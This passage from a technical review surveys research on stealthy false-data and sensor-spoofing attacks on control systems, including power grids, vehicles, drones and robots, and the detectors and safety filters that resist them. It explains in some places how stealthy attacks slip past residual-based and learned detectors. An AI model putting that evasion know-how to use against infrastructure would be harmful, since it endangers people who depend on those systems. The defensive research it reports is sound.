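*Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Dong and Teixeira, 2026) redesigns the detector's observer. In the scalar system with a = 0.8 and a gain of 0.4, only a third of a constant sensor bias stays in the residual, because the estimate absorbs the rest. A separate observer with a gain of 0.1 for the detector would leave two thirds. But a lower gain also leaves more of the ordinary disturbances in the residual, so the lowest gain is not necessarily the best.

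Dong and Teixeira compare gains by the divergence between normal and biased residuals. For each candidate gain, they find the bias that does a specified amount of harm with the smallest divergence. They then choose the gain for which this minimum is largest. A Kalman filter is best for the first instant of an attack, but other gains do better against a bias that persists.

In a simulated building with six rooms and five temperature sensors, the new detector had an average detection delay of 25.0 samples, compared with 43.7 for a Kalman filter, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% of samples. This advantage depends on an accurate model. When the model was off by 10%, the new detector's false-alarm rate rose only to 0.67%, but when the model was off by 20%, the rate reached 8%, twice the Kalman filter's.

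The designer must also specify which sensors an attacker could reach. A version that treated every sensor as exposed was less sensitive than one designed for the sensors under attack. The method cannot help when a constant bias leaves no lasting residual at any gain, as with a bias in the position of the vehicle approaching the barrier.

### False data that fit too well

Illusory attacks on the simulated running robot triggered fewer alarms than unaltered data, which suggested that a detector should also flag unusually small residuals. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) tested this idea on power grids.

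Neural networks that imitate meter readings usually learn by minimising the average squared error. The prediction that minimises it is the average of the plausible readings, which leaves out the meters' unpredictable noise. Nobody would notice the missing noise in the raw readings, because changes in electricity demand are far larger. State estimation removes the part of the readings that a change in the grid's state can explain, so the missing noise shows up as a residual that is too small.

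The remedy is to add a lower threshold to the chi-squared test, which usually raises an alarm only when its statistic is too high. Both thresholds are set from normal data. Like Arnström and Teixeira's test of residual direction, the two-sided test reuses numbers that the system already computes, and it takes less than a microsecond.

On simulated grids with 14 and 118 buses, the two-sided test detected 89% to 99% of the false data from three kinds of neural network, while the usual test detected at most 5%. Both raised false alarms on about 4% of normal data. On the larger grid, the median statistic was 355 for genuine readings and between 8 and 16 for false ones.

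General-purpose anomaly detectors did no better than the usual test, even with the full list of residuals, because they flag data far from the normal cases and very small residuals lie close to the centre. When meter noise was correlated or non-Gaussian, the two-sided test's detection rate fell to between 70% and 88%.

The experiments don't cover attackers who know about the test and add the missing noise back. The test would also miss false data made by adding an error to genuine readings, because those readings keep their noise. Liu, Ning and Reiter's attack, for example, leaves the residual unchanged, so it is neither too large nor too small.

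### Ten learned detectors on one grid

In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) compared ten machine-learning detectors on a simulated 300-bus grid. They used eight families of attack, gave the attacker 10% to 100% of the sensors, and tuned every detector to flag 5% of normal data.

Three of the detectors also received a measure of how well the readings satisfied the power flow equations. These did best, missing between 11% and 14% of attacks on average. The benefit was clearest for a detector that Islam and colleagues tested with and without this measure. Against two fairly simple families of attack, the detector missed about 90% without the measure, but with it missed 12% of one family and 5% of the other. The detectors without the measure caught several families almost every time but usually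 missed a few others.

The best detector missed 10.8% of attacks overall but 73.8% of those from the strongest family. Had Islam and colleagues tested only the other seven families, they would have measured an average miss rate of about 1.8%. The training data included examples from all eight families, so unfamiliarity does not explain the failure.

Combining different kinds of detectors helps against some attacks. When the attacker had access to every sensor, one family of attacks passed the chi-squared test 96% of the time but evaded the learned detectors only 12% of the time. The strongest family, however, passed the chi-squared test 83% of the time and evaded the learned detectors 84% of the time on average.

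### What detection should mean for a risk rating

Ud din and Ahmed studied a simulated car with automatic lane keeping. They tested five learned detectors designed for vehicle networks, a chi-squared test, and a monitor that checks only whether messages arrive. At its threshold, each detector raised false alarms on 1% of normal samples. The table shows the share of samples that triggered an alarm under different kinds of corruption.

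| Corruption | Five learned detectors | Chi-squared test | Missing-message monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 99–100% | 79% | 0% |
| Replayed readings | 65–79% | 8% | 0% |
| Frozen reading | 61–66% | 5% | 0% |
| No readings | 0% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Stealthy false readings | 1.6–2.4% | 0.3% | 0% |

The stealthy readings pushed the car up to 1.25 m from its intended path, which was 0.9 m from the edge of the lane. The car was outside the lane for 9.2 of the attack's 9.6 seconds.

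These alarm rates are low, but they may still reveal the attack. The simulation takes 1,000 samples a second, so a rate of 2.4% means about 230 alarms during the attack, compared with 96 at a rate of 1%. An operator or program that counted alarms might notice the difference. However, the manoeuvre was new to the detectors and might have caused some of the extra alarms, so a fair test would need the alarm count for the same manoeuvre without an attack.

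The study then applied ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The standard rates a risk by how much harm an attack could do and how easy it would be to carry out, regardless of whether anyone would detect it. The stealthy attack therefore got the highest rating, 5, but so did random values, replay, a frozen reading and missing data, though at least one monitor easily detected each of those four.

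ud din and Ahmed propose to include detection with the formula

R = 1 + I × F × E

where I stands for impact, F for feasibility, and E for the share of samples that the best monitor misses. The stealthy attack then scores 4.91, a replay 1.83 and a frozen reading 2.35.

The share of missed samples is a questionable choice for E. A detector that flags 66% of samples will raise its first alarm against a frozen reading within a few thousandths of a second, and the remaining 34% hardly matter after that. Safety depends on whether a credible alarm comes early enough to prevent the harm and whether the car responds correctly. The formula also inherits the problem with testing against a fixed set of attacks. Before a manufacturer gives replay a low rating because its detectors caught one particular replay, it should find out how much harm a replay adapted to those detectors could do.

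## How can a system stay safe without knowing which sensors are false?

A system can stay safe without finding out which sensors are false, as long as enough of its sensors are true. Avoiding danger can take fewer true sensors than working out the system's exact state.

### Why three sensors tolerate a false one and two do not

Suppose the vehicle has two identical position sensors, at most one of them false, and they read −0.5 and −0.7. Leaving noise aside, these readings could come from a vehicle at −0.5 with a false second sensor or from a vehicle at −0.7 with a false first sensor. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart, because it receives the same numbers in both.

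A third sensor resolves this. At least two of the three are true, so their readings match. Any two matching sensors include a true one, so the value they share is correct. By the same argument, 2s + 1 identical sensors tolerate s false ones. With only 2s sensors, the s false ones can agree on a false value and tie with the s true ones.

Noise keeps true sensors from matching exactly, but the median still works. If at most one of three readings is false, the median always lies within the range of the true ones, however large the false reading's error is. The system gets a usable position without identifying the false sensor.

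Most systems have sensors that measure different quantities, so the general result uses *observability*. A system is observable from a set of sensors if their readings over a short period, together with the model and the known actions, determine its state. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that the state of a linear system can be recovered despite s false sensors if and only if any two different states produce different readings on more than 2s sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, restated this as the requirement that the system remain observable after any 2s sensors are removed, which is easier to check.

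The proof extends the argument about the two position sensors. Suppose two different states both fit the readings, each with at most s false sensors. Excluding every sensor that is false under either state removes at most 2s sensors. The remaining sensors are true under both, so they would give the same readings in either state, and the system is not observable from them.

Conversely, suppose that after removing some set of 2s sensors, the rest cannot distinguish state A from state B. If the true state is A, an attacker can make half of the removed sensors report what they would read in B. The readings are then the same as if the true state were B and the attacker had made the other half report what they would read in A.

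For the vehicle with one false sensor, two position sensors and two speedometers are not enough, because removing both position sensors leaves only speedometers, which cannot measure where the vehicle is. Adding more speedometers would not help. Three position sensors are enough even without a speedometer, because the speed can be calculated from successive positions.

Detecting false sensors takes less redundancy than correcting for them. According to *On Redundant Observability* (2018), a system that remains observable without any 2q of its sensors can detect up to 2q false ones but correct for only q. A system with three angle-of-attack vanes can therefore detect that two are false but correct for only one, and on flight 888T two had frozen.

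These results hold for false readings of any size. Fawzi and colleagues note that a false communication link counts the same as a false sensor. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) gives a sufficient condition for nonlinear systems that, like the linear results, requires fewer than half of the sensors to be false.

### When several sensors count as one

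The theorem leaves the choice of s to the designer, who has to allow for a single cause corrupting several sensors, like the water that froze two of the Airbus vanes. A counterfeit satellite signal can corrupt the readings of three receivers at once, and so can a shared manufacturing defect or a fault in the program that processes them all.

The proof also applies to groups of sensors. If a single cause can corrupt any one group, the system must remain observable after losing any two groups. Nine position sensors from two suppliers fail this test, because removing both suppliers' sensors leaves none. Three sensors from three suppliers pass it, unless they also share a network cable or a piece of software, which makes them a group too. A designer therefore has to identify what the sensors share before deciding how many are needed.

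### Accepting only actions that are safe at every plausible state

Many systems have two sensors for a quantity instead of three, so they cannot always recover their state. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this case in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*. They call a state *plausible* if it could have produced the measurements with at most s sensors false. For every choice of s sensors to distrust, their algorithm finds the states that fit the other readings. Together, these are the plausible states, and they include the true state if at most s sensors are false.

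If the system remains observable after any s sensors are removed, the number of plausible states is finite. Full recovery requires it to remain observable after any 2s are removed. The safety filter then picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier inequality at every plausible state.

For the vehicle with position readings of −0.5 and −0.7 and a known speed of 0.9 m/s, both positions are plausible. The first requires an acceleration u ≤ −0.79 and the second u ≤ −0.34, so the filter accepts only accelerations of at most −0.79, which are safe whichever sensor is false. Averaging the readings would put the vehicle at −0.6 and allow an acceleration of −0.57. If the true position were −0.5, that acceleration would make a collision unavoidable within about a third of a second.

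If the true position is −0.7, the caution makes the vehicle brake harder than it needs to. If the false offset persists, it also keeps the vehicle at least 0.2 m from the barrier.

Tan and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated vehicle that moves in a plane. It had eight sensors, two for each position coordinate and two for the velocity along each axis. Three were false: one for each position coordinate and one for the velocity along the first axis. The vehicle started with both position coordinates and both velocities equal to 1. The false readings described a vehicle that started with the same velocity along the second axis but with the other three values equal to 2.

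The algorithm found four plausible states instead of two. Along each axis, both the true and the false readings were plausible, and every combination of them across the axes implied exactly three false sensors. The filter kept the vehicle inside its permitted area and changed the proposed actions only when necessary.

This set-up also shows why assuming a larger s is not always safer. If all eight sensors had agreed, three could still have been false, including both position sensors for the first axis. Every position along that axis would then have been plausible, so no action could have guaranteed that the vehicle was inside its area. In the simulation, the disagreements ruled this out because explaining them already took three false sensors.

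Tan and colleagues also worked out what a designer can guarantee before any readings arrive. The system can always obey a safety rule if the sensors left after removing any 2s still determine the quantities the rule limits, even if they cannot determine the whole state. With one false sensor among the eight, the planar vehicle can always obey a speed limit, because speed can be determined from both the position and the velocity sensors. There is no such guarantee for a limit on its position, because only two sensors measure each position coordinate directly.

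### Drone tests with one false position reading

With noisy sensors, each plausible state becomes a small region of possible states. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) had already addressed noise in state estimation. In their 2025 drone study, Tan and colleagues extended the idea to the safety filter by tightening each inequality enough to cover the whole region.

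A drone's full dynamics are nonlinear, but its autopilot can follow velocity commands well. The filter therefore used a simple linear model of horizontal motion in which the drone's velocity approaches the commanded velocity. The filter received two readings of each horizontal position and velocity, one of which could be false.

In the hardware tests, the drone flew around a square with corners at ±2.8 m and had to stay within ±3 m. In each test it flew first with an ordinary safety filter and true readings, then with the same filter and one altered position reading, and finally with the new filter while the false reading continued. Tan and colleagues altered the reading in four ways:

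| Altered reading | With the ordinary filter | With the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 m | drone left the permitted area | returned and resumed its route |
| A quarter of the true position | drone left the permitted area | returned and resumed its route |
| True position plus 1.5 m | drone left the permitted area | safe, but kept away from one side |
| True position plus random noise | drone stayed inside | safe |

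In the third row, the filter has to keep two plausible states because a constant offset fits the equations of motion. Both the true position x and the false position x + 1.5 must stay below 3 m, so the drone has to stay below 1.5 m and cannot follow its route out to 2.8 m. The filter can discard a fixed or scaled reading, because such a reading conflicts with the velocity readings whenever the drone moves along that axis.

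The drone carried two flight controllers, each with its own satellite receiver, inertial unit, magnetometer and barometer. In the reported tests, however, the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first controller's output, and software altered one of the two sets. The tests therefore did not include the ordinary disagreements between two real units or physical interference with a sensor. Both controllers also ran the same version of the autopilot software, and a counterfeit satellite signal could have reached both receivers.

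### A robot that has to keep moving

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) extended the method to nonlinear systems in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*. For each set of sensors that could all be true, the filter estimates an earlier state, uses the model to predict later readings, and discards the estimate if the actual readings don't match. Tan and colleagues assume the sensors are independent.

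The example is a simulated wheeled robot that must stay within 3 units of a centre line. Five sensors measure its two position coordinates, its distance and direction from a fixed point, and its heading. The two position sensors gave false readings, which matched a robot that had started at the same place but pointed in a slightly different direction. A remote controller used only those two sensors. Without protection, its data showed the robot on the intended path while the real robot left the permitted band. With the new filter, which used all five sensors, the robot stayed within the band.

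The filter did not correct the remote controller's information, so the robot could be safe without doing its job. Likewise, such a filter can stop a learned controller from acting dangerously on a false state, but the controller still needs an accurate state to do useful work.

### The number of combinations

Checking every set of sensors that could be false takes

p! / [ s! (p − s)! ]

calculations for p sensors. That is 56 for eight sensors with three false, 462 for eleven with five false, and 352,716 for 21 with ten false. The filter has to finish them before the next action is due. Finding the plausible states is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem.

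In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) avoid listing the plausible states. They split the system's motion into separate parts, each with its own rate of growth or decay. Each sensor that responds to a part gives a value for it, and the algorithm keeps the values that come from enough sensors. For each limit in the safety rule, it then adds up the worst remaining value from every part, even if no plausible state combines those values.

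The result is safe but more cautious than necessary. Suppose the vehicle's plausible states were −0.5 m at 0.4 m/s and −0.7 m at 0.9 m/s. Checking both states would allow an acceleration of −0.34. Combining the nearer position with the higher speed would require −0.79, although no plausible state has both.

In a simulated unstable system with four state variables and eleven sensors, five of them false, the faster filter and two filters that listed every plausible state all kept the system in its safe set. The faster filter changed the proposed actions more than the other two did, though the amounts were comparable. An intermediate version checks combinations for only some of the parts, so a designer can use more computing time to make the filter less cautious.

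The algorithm needs more redundancy than the basic filter. In the test, nine sensors responded to each part of the motion, so the correct value always had at least four true votes. The five false sensors could add at most one false value with four or more votes.

### Where does a bound on the estimation error come from?

A filter that allows for estimation error, like the one Stafström and colleagues tested, needs a bound on that error. If the estimated position is −0.7 m and the error is at most 0.2 m, the vehicle could be at −0.5 m, so the filter requires −0.79 again. This method takes less computation than listing plausible states and works even if every sensor is slightly wrong.

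The bounded-error filter assumes a limit on how wrong the estimate can be, while the plausible-state filter assumes a limit on how many sensors can be false. If a false sensor moves the estimate to −1.0 while the vehicle is at −0.5, a bounded-error filter with an allowance of 0.2 m permits an unsafe acceleration of −0.12. A plausible-state filter with a second, true position sensor still requires −0.79. But if both sensors are false by the same 0.2 m, only the bounded-error filter covers the error.

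In normal operation, engineers can derive the error bound from sensor noise and disturbances. Under attack, the bound has to come from something that limits the attacker. For a stable system, engineers can use the anomaly detector's threshold to bound the peak error as long as the attack is stealthy, but no such bound exists for an unstable system.

In *Safety-Preserving Filters Against Stealthy Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, Escudero, Murguia and colleagues make these assumptions explicit. Their filter sits beside the plant and modifies commands that arrive over a network. They calculate every state an attacker could drive the plant into, then choose the filter so that all those states are safe and ordinary commands change as little as possible. The calculation assumes that the false signals stay within known limits. For stealthy attacks, it also uses the requirement that the residual stay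 below the detector's threshold.

Escudero and colleagues justify the limits by pointing out that attackers have limited power, bandwidth and computing resources. That may be reasonable for interference with a physical signal, but it is harder to justify for someone who can overwrite a number in a message, unless the receiver rejects values outside a set range. If an attacker doesn't mind triggering the detector, the argument depends entirely on the assumed limits on the signals.

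### Acting in order to learn which sensor is false

A controller can also choose actions that help identify the false sensor. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) starts with an anomaly detector that raises a separate alarm for each part of the state estimate. The method combines these alarms with a diagram of which sensors contribute to each part to update the probability that each sensor is under attack.

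When a sensor's reliability is uncertain, the program computes one state estimate with that sensor and another without it. It then picks the action for which the two estimates predict the most different readings, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The action must keep the predicted next state safe under both estimates, as in a plausible-state filter with two states. After the next reading arrives, the program updates the probability that the sensor is reliable and stops using the sensor if that probability is too low.

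The method works only if an action's effect depends on the state. Otherwise, the action shifts both predictions equally and their difference stays the same. This happens with the vehicle near the barrier, so no pattern of braking and accelerating would show which of its two position sensors had a constant offset.

Andersson and Dán tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole, using a wheel encoder, a camera and an inertial unit. They ran each of four attack scenarios 50 times, adding constant errors to one or more sensors. In the scenarios with longer attacks, the pole fell in every run with each older method they tested. Those methods reduced the influence of suspicious readings or relied on the model's predictions, which became less accurate as the attack continued. The new method failed much less often.

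A version that only interpreted the alarms, without choosing informative actions, achieved most of this improvement over the older methods. Choosing informative actions helped mainly when the attacks involved several sensors. In one scenario, the attack on the encoder ended while the inertial unit was still under attack, and the version with informative actions began to trust the encoder again sooner.

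The false readings in these tests were large enough to trigger alarms. If the detector missed the corruption, the program would be unlikely to treat the sensor as suspect or test it.

### An emergency controller beside the plant

If an attacker can reach only the network, a safety check and a simple controller can run at the plant, using measurements that never cross the network. *A Data-Driven Approach To Preserve Safety and Reference Tracking* (Attar and Lucia, 2024) describes such a design. The main controller is remote, and the attacker can alter both the measurements sent to the controller and the commands it returns.

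For every command, the local check computes all the states the plant could reach in the next step, given bounded disturbances. If any of them lies outside the region where the main controller can keep the plant safe, an emergency controller takes over. It steers the plant towards one of several safe resting points and keeps control until the plant gets there. The emergency controller doesn't use any information about the plant's intended task, so it can be much simpler than the main controller.

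Attar and Lucia use recorded data to compute a set of models that includes the true one, and require each action to be safe for every model in the set, so designers don't need an exact model.

An earlier design by the same two researchers switched to the emergency controller at every alarm, which interrupted the plant's work more than necessary. In the new design, the remote controller starts from the last trustworthy measurement and uses the models to predict the range of possible current states. It uses these predictions to control the plant, and switches to the emergency controller only when the range includes unsafe states or when control based on the predictions no longer brings the plant closer to its target.

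In simulations of a chemical reactor, the average tracking error was 1.22 without attacks. With attacks on the reactor's measurements, it was 1.59 under the new design and 6.05 under the earlier one. In the first of the three attacks, the remote controller worked from predictions for more than 40 steps before the emergency controller took over. The emergency controller never had to act in the other two.

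Like message authentication, this protects against interference on the network but not against a sensor that produces false readings. The design therefore reduces the number of components that must be trustworthy, and the 2s rule applies again to the few sensors beside the plant.

### When no action is safe at every plausible state

A plausible-state filter keeps the system safe only if it can always find an acceptable action. Such an action exists if the system meets the 2s condition and its barrier function is valid at every state. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that, with less redundancy, it is hard to verify in advance that an acceptable action will always exist, and that under some attacks no controller can remove the risk.

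A pendulum that must stay within 0.25 radians of upright might have two angle sensors, one of them false. If one reads 0.2 radians to the right and the other 0.2 radians to the left, the first reading requires a push to the left and the second a push to the right. No push satisfies both, and without any push the pendulum falls.

An attacker can also create this situation with a false sensor. If the sensor puts the vehicle at −0.1 m while it moves at 0.9 m/s, the inequality requires an acceleration of −1.68, which the brakes cannot deliver. Full braking is still the right response because it stops the vehicle whatever its true position, but it also lets the attacker stop the vehicle at will.

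In the drone tests, the fallback was a command to hold zero velocity. This is sensible in an empty test area if the autopilot can measure the drone's velocity. The false readings entered after the autopilot computed its own velocity estimate, so they did not affect its ability to hover. If an attacker also corrupted that estimate by 0.1 m/s, a drone trying to hover in the middle of the permitted area would reach the edge in 30 seconds.

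Other systems cannot stop safely, or cannot stop at all. An aeroplane needs airspeed to stay in the air, a balancing robot falls without continuous control, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Some chemical reactions keep producing heat after the inflow stops, so shutting off the cooling along with everything else could cause overheating.

Stopping can remove the information a system needs to recover. The wheeled robot in Tan and colleagues' nonlinear study can work out its state from any three of its five sensors, but only while it is moving. When it is stationary, its position readings contain no information about its heading, so if the heading sensor might be false, the robot cannot determine which way it is facing. It has to move to find out, and its first movement must be safe for every heading it might have.
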